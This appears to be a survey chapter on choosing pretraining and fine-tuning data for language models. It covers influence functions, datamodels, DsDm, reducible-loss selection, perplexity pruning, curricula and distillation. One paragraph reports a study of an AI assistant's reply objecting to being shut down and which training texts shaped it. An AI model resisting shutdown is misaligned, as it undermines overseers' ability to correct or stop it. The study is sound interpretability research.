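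$$\mathcal{L}(z',\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}(z',\theta_t) \approx -\,\eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_t)$$

If the gradient of the loss on a training document and the gradient of the target loss have a positive dot product, a small training step on that document lowers the target loss. Multiplying the dot product by the learning rate $\eta_t$ at each saved checkpoint and adding the results gives an estimate of the document's total contribution to lowering the target loss.

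Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the dot products at three checkpoints are 4, 1 and −2. The contributions are 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, for a total of 0.03. The document helped overall but did harm at the last checkpoint, much as the dog example did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. An estimate from the final checkpoint alone would be negative, although the total is positive.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only a few checkpoints makes the estimate less accurate. The derivation also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, with no momentum carried over from earlier steps. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call training on single examples unrealistic because it would be far too slow. Tracing also measures something slightly different from an influence function. With the gradients in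 the table above, tracing would count the document as helpful, because the next step on it would lower the target loss. The influence function estimates where the parameters would settle if training continued to the end.

### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a trained model's loss from the list of documents in its training set. To build one, researchers train models on different subsets, record the loss on a target, and fit a simple function to the results. The usual choice is linear, which gives each document $i$ a fixed weight $\beta_i$:

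$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of documents used for training. Suppose a developer has four documents, can train on only two of them, and has made four trial runs.

| Training documents | Loss on the target |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.7 |
| A and D | 2.6 |
| B and D | 2.9 |
| B and C | 2.5 |

Adding the first two losses and subtracting the third leaves twice the weight of A, so $\beta_A = (2.7+2.6-2.9)/2 = 1.2$. The first run then gives $\beta_B = 1.5$, the second gives $\beta_D = 1.4$, and the fourth gives $\beta_C = 1.0$. A and C have the smallest weights, so they form the best pair, with a predicted loss of 2.2, although none of the trial runs used that pair.

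The prediction could still be wrong. If A and C explain the same thing, training on both might give a loss of 2.5, and the developer would have done better with C and D, which have a predicted loss of 2.4. A linear datamodel can't represent this overlap, because it gives each document the same effect whatever else is in the set.

Even so, linear datamodels can work very well. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested them on networks that classify small photographs. The datamodels' predictions for new subsets of the training images matched the networks' real outputs almost perfectly once the team averaged 100 networks per subset to remove noise. Nobody can train language models that many times, so the main application to web text estimates the weights from gradients instead.

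### Web text chosen by its measured effect

In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used datamodels to choose pretraining text from C4, which they cut into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. They used four targets: LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage; SQuAD, questions about Wikipedia excerpts; Jeopardy, trivia questions; and CS-Algorithms, small computing problems. For each target, they averaged the datamodel weights over a sample of questions, kept the pieces with the smallest averages, and trained a 125-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. They then tested the model on other questions from the same target.

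For comparison, they also chose text by its similarity to the target questions, once with a classifier of the kind used for GPT-3 and once with importance sampling. Neither method consistently beat random selection, and both failed to beat it on SQuAD and CS-Algorithms. DsDm, the datamodel method, beat random selection on all four targets, and the similarity methods matched DsDm only on LAMBADA. Small models trained on the text DsDm selected also performed about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with ten times the computing power. Performance fell as the team included lower-ranked text, which is good evidence that the ranking was informative.

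The text DsDm chose often looked poor. For SQuAD, the similarity methods picked the sort of prose an editor would expect, including passages about the Greek Old Testament, Soviet wartime command and medieval churches. DsDm's top-ranked pieces included a garbled advertisement for leather sofas in Toronto and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by lines such as "There can be adventurer soils." Engstrom and colleagues point out that the advertisement poses a question and the dictionary entry resembles an answer, so both have some connection to the target. For Jeopardy and CS-Algorithms, much of the text DsDm chose seemed to be nonsense.

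DsDm ranked incoherent pages lowest, as a quality filter would, but it also ranked some question-and-answer text among them. Models trained on the lowest-ranked text did worse than models trained on random text. The researchers compare these examples to mislabelled data, though they did not establish what was wrong with them. The forum posts that worked well as a reference set in *DataComp-LM* were also questions and answers, so that format alone doesn't make a page useful.

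Developers usually want a model that can do more than one task, so the team selected text for LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy together, trained larger models on it, and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. This time the similarity methods selected text resembling their usual target, a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The table gives the mean accuracy on the 15 benchmarks and three individual results. NewsQA tests reading comprehension and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

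| Model and training text | Mean | NewsQA | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, DsDm | 38.3 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 42.3 |
| 1.3 billion, random | 36.3 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 44.9 |
| 1.3 billion, classifier | 35.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 42.7 |
| 1.3 billion, importance sampling | 35.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 40.4 |
| 1.8 billion, random, twice the computing power | 38.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 50.1 |

On average, choosing text with DsDm improved the model as much as doubling the computing power. The gains were largest on reading comprehension and general knowledge, the subjects of two of the three targets, while the score on HellaSwag fell. When the team targeted LAMBADA alone, the general knowledge score dropped below that of a model trained on randomly selected text. The similarity methods did not beat random selection even with the same three targets as DsDm, so the choice of targets doesn't explain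 why DsDm did better.

### What influential text looks like

Influence functions can also show which training documents most influenced a particular answer. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer begs its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model's passages were related to the reply in theme, even where they shared hardly any words with it.

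Influence was usually spread over many passages, so typical answers did not seem to come from memorising a few of them. A passage had a noticeable influence only when words related to the question came before words related to the answer. An expert who judged a page by its facts would consider both orders equally good.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how models with 7 and 35 billion parameters answered factual and simple mathematical questions. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which had to answer more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and 0%, though some of the missing answers and intermediate steps appeared elsewhere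 in the 5 million documents.

The influential documents for mathematics showed how to do the calculation. For 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for finding a slope in 16 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. A page can therefore be useful for a problem without containing its answer if it shows the method.

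Text from Stack Exchange was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the full sample, and other code was about twice as common. Both were about as common among the documents with the most negative influence, so adding code indiscriminately might not help. The study covered only 2.5 billion tokens and may have missed more influential documents outside that sample.

Even for plain facts, the most useful text often doesn't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all of C4 for passages that led an 8-billion-parameter model to its factual answers. They compared a gradient method, TrackStar, with BM25, a text search that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 85% of facts, compared with 52% for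 TrackStar.

The team then trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. When both methods searched only sentences from Wikipedia, the rises were 0.90% and 0.41%. Sentences already known to state the fact produced a rise of 0.52%. TrackStar has a natural advantage in a one-step test because it uses the gradients of the same finished model, but the test did involve real training.

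Many of TrackStar's passages supported an educated guess. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about an unrelated professor called Alemayehu, whose name makes an Ethiopian city more likely. For a question about someone's native language, the top passage said the person was born in Amsterdam, which suggests Dutch. Other results were errors. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and games. In larger and better-trained models, influential passages stated the fact more often, so influence may be closer to what a reader would call relevance in today's largest models.

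### How far the estimates can be trusted

Koh and Liang checked their influence estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of test example. In response, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers run such checks, since a poor match can come from the check as well as from the estimate.

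Part of the problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a single lowest point. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so researchers replace it with a related matrix $G$ and add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the altered formula approximates how the current model would change if it fitted one example slightly better or worse while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they are now. This can differ considerably from the effect of retraining without the example. Grosse and colleagues tested their method against this altered goal and expect it to miss larger reorganisations of the model during training.

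Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more direct test in November 2026. They removed every sentence in which their software detected a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the remaining text. If only the original model learned the construction, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good influence method should rank them highly. The models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

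Researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than an incorrect version with "herself". They then counted how many of the top ten had the grammatical property being tested. With the best methods, the share was as high as 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 found the reflexives perfectly by matching the word. Many of the other sentences that the influence methods ranked highly were indirectly relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" also links a boy to a masculine pronoun.

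Facts were harder to trace. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how models learn, since removing the sentences that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only the rarer of the two, lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by just 3.2 points, from 20.5%. But 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a correction in the calculation that gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

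Estimates of usefulness also vary with the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and the predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods used the same kind of information. A developer who replaces a gradient method with a simple text search to save compute is therefore likely to get a substantially different ranking.

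### Deleting toxic documents or penalising toxic words

The earlier experiment on toxic output, in which deleting the most influential documents worked poorly, comes from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents with influence functions. Even deleting half of the documents cut toxicity by only a third, while perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%.

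An ordinary filter, which judges documents by their text, was better at choosing whole documents to remove than estimates of influence were. When the team instead replaced documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged, the average toxicity score of the model's most toxic response to each prompt fell by 39%. Perplexity improved slightly, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell only from 45% to 44%. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, since the same classifier also scored the results.

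One reason for the failure was that documents ranked highly because of common words and punctuation, which influence all kinds of output. The team corrected for this by subtracting each document's influence on harmless responses from its influence on toxic ones. They also scored every token separately, since a long document may contain only one offensive phrase. From the documents with the strongest and densest signals, they selected high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text. They kept the documents but changed the training loss to

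$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where $T$ contains the selected tokens. The first sum is the usual loss on the remaining tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so the model learns to make the selected tokens less likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Across four models of up to about a billion parameters, the average score of the most toxic of 25 responses fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The probability of at least one toxic response fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. The largest models lost some fluency, with perplexity rising from 17.8 to 23.0 in the worst case. Applying the same penalty while further training finished models largely avoided this loss.

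This is strong evidence that the complete procedure works, but it doesn't show how much the influence scores contributed, because the procedure changed both which text was chosen and what training did with it. A classifier that needs little compute could have marked toxic words for the same penalty, and Coalson and colleagues did not test that alternative. Matlin and colleagues make a similar objection, and add that Coalson's team used all its selections on the same body of text it had drawn them from.

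### From past influence to future value

Even a perfectly accurate influence score would not show that a developer should find more documents like the highest-scoring ones, since the model may already have learned what they contain. Chang and colleagues also saw signs that a page that was essential early in training may have a low score. For the most common facts, fewer of the highest-scoring passages stated the fact, possibly because the model had learned it so early that such passages had little effect on the finished model.

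Matlin and colleagues therefore separate several claims that people tend to confuse. Attribution can show which documents contributed to an ability. Reading those documents can suggest which shared feature matters, but the suggestion may be wrong because they often share a subject, a source and a style. Only an experiment that changes the training data can show whether adding more of such text helps. Engstrom and colleagues ran this kind of experiment by training new models on the text DsDm chose, and showed that it helped on DsDm's own targets. DsDm doesn't explain why the sofa advertisement helped, so nobody can use it to write a rule for finding such text elsewhere.

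Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should lead to a reusable rule to justify the computing it uses. A researcher might find that worked calculations account for a gain in mathematics, build a selector for them that needs little computing, and apply it to a new collection of text. The selector should then be compared with simpler methods, such as filtering by perplexity, an ordinary quality classifier, or adjusting the mixture of sources. Each method would get the same total amount of computing, including whatever it took to discover the rule. If attribution used 20 units out of 100 and a classifier used 2, the first model would have 80 units left for training and the second 98. The tests should also include types of task not used in the attribution. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules found this way don't outperform the simpler methods.

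The largest computation in DsDm was calculating gradients for every piece of C4 on four small models. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about three times as much computing as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training compute DsDm effectively doubled. Engstrom and colleagues say that this computation becomes relatively small for larger models, and that developers can reuse the gradients for other targets. If DsDm also doubled the effective compute of larger models, a single use would save more computing than it took once the model had a little over 2 billion parameters.

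## How does usefulness change as the model learns and the budget grows?

DsDm chose its text before the final training run, using fixed scores. But Matlin and colleagues stress that a text's value depends on the model's checkpoint and the remaining training budget. Researchers have tried to account for the checkpoint by scoring text against what the model has learned so far, and for the budget by studying how strict a filter should be.

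### The loss that training can still remove

A high loss on a passage can mean that the model has a lot to learn from it, or that nobody could predict it. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, distinguished these cases with a reference model, which had already trained on a sample of the kind of data they wanted the new model to handle. The reducible loss of a text $x$ at step $t$ is

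$$R_t(x) = L(x;\theta_t) - L(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current model and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The reference model's loss estimates how much loss would remain after the model had learned from similar data.

Here are three invented texts about blood pressure, with invented losses.

| Text | Expert's score out of 10 | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
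|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entry by a cardiologist | 9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| List of random serial numbers for monitors | 1 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Plain forum post on using a monitor at home | 4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

An expert would pick the cardiologist's entry, but the model already predicts it about as well as the reference model does. A developer who looked for the highest loss would pick the serial numbers, which neither model can predict. The forum post has the most reducible loss, because the reference model has learned to predict this kind of text and the current model hasn't yet. If further training lowers the current model's loss on the post to 2.3, the post's reducible loss falls to 0.1 and it no longer stands out.

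It may seem odd to judge what a text teaches by how well another model predicts it. The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be what the model has learned so far, $x$ a candidate text and $H$ the target data. Then

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid x,D)}{P(H\mid D)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid H,D)}{P(x\mid D)}$$

The left side is how much learning $x$ would help the model predict the target. The right side is how much learning the target would help it predict $x$, which is the drop in the loss on $x$. A developer can therefore train once on the target data instead of training separately on every candidate. In practice, the researchers trained a small reference model only on $H$ and never updated it. Neural networks also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. In a test on handwritten digits, these approximations lowered the rank correlation with a much more careful calculation to about 0.5.

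The method still sped up training. At each step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch and trained on the tenth of it with the highest reducible loss. On a million clothing photographs from the web, many wrongly labelled, the method reached the same accuracy as random selection in 18 times fewer steps on average. In the main comparison, it used 2.7 times less computing, even including the reference model's share, although that model was only 62% accurate.

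On a set of small photographs with a tenth of the labels deliberately corrupted, random selection ended at 50% accuracy and selection by reducible loss ended at 60%. Selecting the examples with the highest current loss ended at 4%, because it kept picking mislabeled examples. Selecting the examples with the lowest reference loss, regardless of what the current model had already learned, ended at 43%, worse than random. A quality filter has the same weakness, since it can remove noise but doesn't measure whether the model can still learn from the remaining examples.

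Nearly all of these experiments were on image classification, with two on small language tasks. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single tokens in language models. They first trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and followed its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The model had little to learn from most of these tokens, even on pages worth training on. About 51% had a low loss throughout, so the model had already learned them. The loss fell noticeably on 26%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

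Rho-1 computes the reducible loss of every token and trains only on the tokens where it is highest, keeping 60% of all tokens for the smaller model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The model still reads the other tokens as context, but doesn't learn to predict them. Across nine math tests, the smaller model averaged 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same text. The larger model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

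Some of this gain may come from the reference model's training data, half a billion tokens of curated and AI-written mathematics that the ordinary model never saw. Without a high-quality reference set, the method improved average results by at most 3.3%. So Rho-1 still needs expert judgment to choose what the reference model learns from, but nobody has to judge each passage. *ssToken* (2025) applies Rho-1's idea to fine-tuning and reports that methods with a reference model have substantially outperformed training on all the data, though it calls for more practical and flexible methods.

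### Easy examples or hard ones

A simpler approach ranks examples by difficulty and discards part of the range. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) works out mathematically which part to keep for a very simple learner. The learner has to find a boundary from random points, each labeled by which side it falls on. Points closer to the boundary are harder.

Keeping the easy examples gave lower error than keeping the hard ones when examples were scarce relative to the number of parameters, but the reverse was true when examples were plentiful. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, which a learner with little data needs most. Once it has learned that, only the hard examples, which lie near the boundary, add information. The same reversal occurred in an image classifier trained on parts of a standard set of photographs.

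They also found that error could fall much faster than usual as the kept set grew, if each larger set came from a larger pool and a stricter cut. Because the comparison is between sets of equal size, it shows which examples to keep when their number is fixed. It doesn't show that a developer who can train on everything should throw any of it away. The simple learner's data also has no wrong labels, whereas some of the hardest text on the web is hard because it is garbage.

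Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, tested difficulty as a way to choose pretraining text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a random part of a corpus, used it to compute the perplexity of every other document, and tried keeping only the documents with low, medium or high perplexity. This model was trained on the same mixture of text as the documents it scored, unlike the Wikipedia-trained models used in some filters, so its perplexity was closer to a measure of difficulty.

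The team used two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, and about 16% of it is general web text. About 81% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl. The scores are averages over 33 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

| Corpus | Parameters | All documents | Best half | Which half was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 billion | 13.7 | 15.6 | highest perplexity |
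| The Pile | 3 billion | 18.6 | 20.7 | highest perplexity |
| Dolma | 1 billion | 13.8 | 15.4 | middle |
| Dolma | 3 billion | 19.2 | 19.8 | middle |

Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts the best range for a new corpus. One plausible reason for the difference is that the hard half of the Pile is mostly ordinary web pages, which are underrepresented there because of its many other sources, while the hardest pages in a corpus of mostly web text are more likely to be garbage. An earlier study of perplexity pruning, *When Less is More* (2023), also got good results by keeping data from the middle of the range. With its larger reference models, keeping the middle 30% or 50% of the data worked better than keeping the middle 70%.

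The selection from the Pile would surprise most experts. It nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of biomedical papers, physics and mathematics papers, and code by at least a factor of three. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 21.8 to 25.8 on world knowledge but fell from 4.9 to 2.9 on symbolic problems, a loss that a single average over 33 tasks doesn't show. Specialised text can be fairly predictable token by token and still teach something that ordinary pages don't.

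### Putting text in order

If a model needs different text at different stages, the order in which it sees that text should matter. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues proposed curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and adds harder ones. Difficulty is measured by the loss of a model that has already been trained. Others have tried the reverse order, and for years the results conflicted.

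For *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test when the order of training examples matters. They combined three orders (easy first, hard first and random) with 180 schedules for how quickly the training set grew. With 35,200 training steps, no order gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. Starting with easy examples helped when they cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps, and when they corrupted some of the labels. Similar networks learned the images in much the same order whatever their random starting point, which may be why imposing an order usually added little.

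Language-model pretraining resembles the cases where order helped, since web text is noisy and most runs see each page only a few times. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared six measures of difficulty across more than 200 models, most with half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of text. The best curricula matched random order's accuracy in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The advantage was largest early in training and often shrank towards the end, which fits the older result about short budgets.

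Some of the gains from a curriculum lasted after training switched to random order. When the team used a curriculum for the first 10 billion tokens and random order for the next 10 billion, the final model scored up to 3.5% higher than one trained in random order throughout. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the gain was about 3.1%. A curriculum also filters the data if training stops before the hardest text, so the team took the text that some of their best models had seen, shuffled it, and trained again. Training on the shuffled text worked better than training on a random sample but worse than training on the same text in order. However, the team kept the learning rate fixed. Developers usually lower it during training, which would change how much the hard text at the end matters.

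Simple measurements of the text worked better than a model's score for it. The most effective were how much the text could be compressed, how varied its vocabulary was, and how it scored on a standard readability formula. Ordering by perplexity helped early and then hurt, probably because it left the noisiest pages until last. Like high loss, perplexity alone doesn't distinguish difficult pages from meaningless ones.

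Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, used a more informative signal from the model. They trained a model on documents in random order, saved checkpoints, and used gradient tracing to estimate how much each document helped with all the others at each stage. They then trained a new model on the documents sorted by those estimates. For comparison, they also tried an order a teacher might choose, starting with speech addressed to children, then dialogue, and finally books and an easy-to-read version of Wikipedia.

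The models had about 100 million parameters and trained for up to ten passes over 10 million words of text. Orders based on influence beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for models that fill in missing words, and up to 4.6 points for models that predict the next word. The teacher's order was much less reliable overall. But on the dataset and type of model that produced the 12.4-point gain, it beat random order by 11.8 points, and it doesn't require training a first model.

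It isn't clear that influence scores gave the right order either, because sorting from low to high did about as well as sorting from high to low. The researchers suggest that sorting may help mainly by putting similar documents into the same batch. They also tried training on one band of influence scores at a time and dropping each band after its stage. For next-word models, this was the worst schedule, 3 to 5 points below random order. Covering the whole dataset in every pass seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model had judged the difficulty.

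*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining (2026)* gives another reason for modest expectations. It compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty and found that models went through the same phases of learning in all four. The order changed how long a model spent in each phase and which data it saw during that phase. Random order made training less stable in smaller models, but the difference narrowed as model size increased. Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source, so the experiments don't show which of the two caused these effects.

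### When the filtered text runs out

Choosing which text to use, and in what order, matters less once the model has read all of it several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating the same text had diminishing returns after about four passes. Ankner and colleagues later found the same limit whether or not the text had been pruned. With half the documents removed, a model reaches its fourth pass after half as many tokens, and pruning helped only up to a budget of twice the size of the original corpus.

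This limit affects large models today. The strictly filtered *DataComp-LM* dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so four passes give 15.2 trillion. A model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion by a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and developers often train for longer than that.

A simple calculation shows how unfiltered text can overtake filtered text. Suppose a filter keeps the best 10 billion tokens from a pool of 100 billion. Each billion tokens of kept text improves the model by 10 units, and each billion of discarded text improves it by 1 unit, so one pass over the whole pool adds 100 + 90 = 190 units. Suppose also that each of the first four passes over a text gives the full improvement and later passes give none.

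| Training budget | Passes over filtered text | Improvement | Passes over whole pool | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 40 billion | 4 | 400 | 0.4 | 76 |
| 200 billion | 20 | 400 | 2 | 380 |
| 400 billion | 40 | 400 | 4 | 760 |

The filter classifies every page correctly, and up to 40 billion tokens it makes training five times as effective. After that, more training on the filtered text adds nothing, and at about 211 billion tokens the whole pool becomes more useful. A developer with a budget between these two amounts would do best with a looser filter. For a budget of 100 billion tokens, for example, the filter should keep 25 billion, which the model would see four times. Goyal and colleagues argued in 2024 that filters should become less strict as the computing budget grows, based on experiments with models that combine images and text.

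Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which nothing is filtered out. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, applied five filters to them, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the unfiltered pool and each filtered version for as long as more training seemed to help. The mildest filter, which requires a page to contain a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. A filter for repetitive pages kept 45%, one for English kept 28%, the rules behind RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full *DataComp-LM* recipe kept 2%.

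Models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the filtered versions. The comparison with the strictest filter is rather one-sided, because that filter left only about 14 million tokens. The mildest filter left about 340 million, so the comparison with it is better evidence that pages which fail even a basic check can be useful for training. The researchers measured loss on three other collections, including the filtered collections C4 and FineWeb-Edu, so the models trained on unfiltered text were better at predicting even the sort of text that filters are designed to keep. The experiments with *QuRating* showed that lower loss doesn't guarantee better results on tasks, so this is weaker evidence about what the models could do.

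Small models did not benefit in the same way. For models with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to catch up with training on four of the five filtered versions. In the calculation above, suppose each billion tokens of discarded text makes a small model worse by half a unit, because it takes up capacity the model needs for other things. One pass over the whole pool is then worth 100 − 45 = 55 units, and four passes are worth 220, so the pool never reaches the filtered text's 400. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text in components that don't interfere with the rest, and they prove that this happens in a much simpler mathematical model.

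One experiment tested how bad the text could get by adding documents with all their words in random order. For a 330-million-parameter model, adding shuffled text eventually lowered the loss, in amounts up to several times that of the ordinary text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France contains "France" and "Paris", so it still carries some information. The shuffled text didn't help the model predict the first word of a document, when it can't yet tell which kind of document it is reading. That fits the idea that large models learn to treat the two kinds differently.

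A model has no cue to keep false statements in ordinary prose separate from the rest of what it learns. The researchers expect that a model which often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that it is. A larger budget therefore does less to make up for inaccuracy than for other flaws in judged quality. The researchers argue that such false statements are rare on the web. Among pages that matched keywords from a set of astronomy questions, an average of 2.0 per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. This was a brief check on four school and university subjects, and it provides little evidence about topics where popular errors outnumber corrections.

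It is uncertain how soon this will matter to leading developers. The crossover comes later for larger pools. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool to beat the best result from RefinedWeb's rules, about three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ computing operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs and ten times the 2030 figure in a forecast they cite. The estimate also extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

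Until then, developers will usually run out of computing power before they run out of text, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when that happens. They also cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which repeating high-quality text could beat using a larger, loosely filtered collection when computing power was limited. A developer can estimate which situation applies before training by dividing the planned number of training tokens by the number left after filtering. If the result is well above four, the filter is probably too strict, even if the pages it keeps are good.

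## Does the strongest expert make the best teacher?

Supervised fine-tuning can use so few examples that people write or check every one, so expert judgment ought to matter a great deal. An influential early experiment suggested that it did. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

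The team concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style and format to use in its answers. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning. In another test, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered answers from Stack Exchange led to responses rated half a point more helpful, on a six-point scale, than fine-tuning it on 2,000 unfiltered ones.

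In this case, the data judged to be higher quality was also more useful for training, but the goal was to produce chat responses that looked good to a reader. The filter also removed answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person, so it selected for style as well as substance. Solving hard problems is a different goal, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested.

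### Better models that taught worse

A demonstration of reasoning usually includes a trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. In distillation, developers collect traces from a strong model, the teacher, and train another model, the student, on them.

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such a dataset. In each, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. Most experiments used DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, as the teacher. They then tried two smaller teachers on the same questions.

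| Teacher | Student's average, code questions | Student's average, math questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a better problem solver than QwQ-32B, scoring 8 points higher on a test of graduate-level science and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance questions. QwQ-32B was still the better teacher on average, though not for every target. A student trained on QwQ-32B's math demonstrations scored 4 points lower on code than one trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

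Checking the answers brought no gain either. The team generated 63,200 answers to math questions and compared several ways of keeping half of them. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. In code and science, too, no filter did clearly better than using everything. Filtering the questions, however, did help. The best filters kept the code questions that a model rated hardest and the math questions that drew the longest responses, and they improved results by about 4 to 6 points over a random choice.

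Quantity mattered more than it had for LIMA. The final dataset of 1.2 million examples produced a better student model than hand-curated reasoning sets of about 1,000 examples did.

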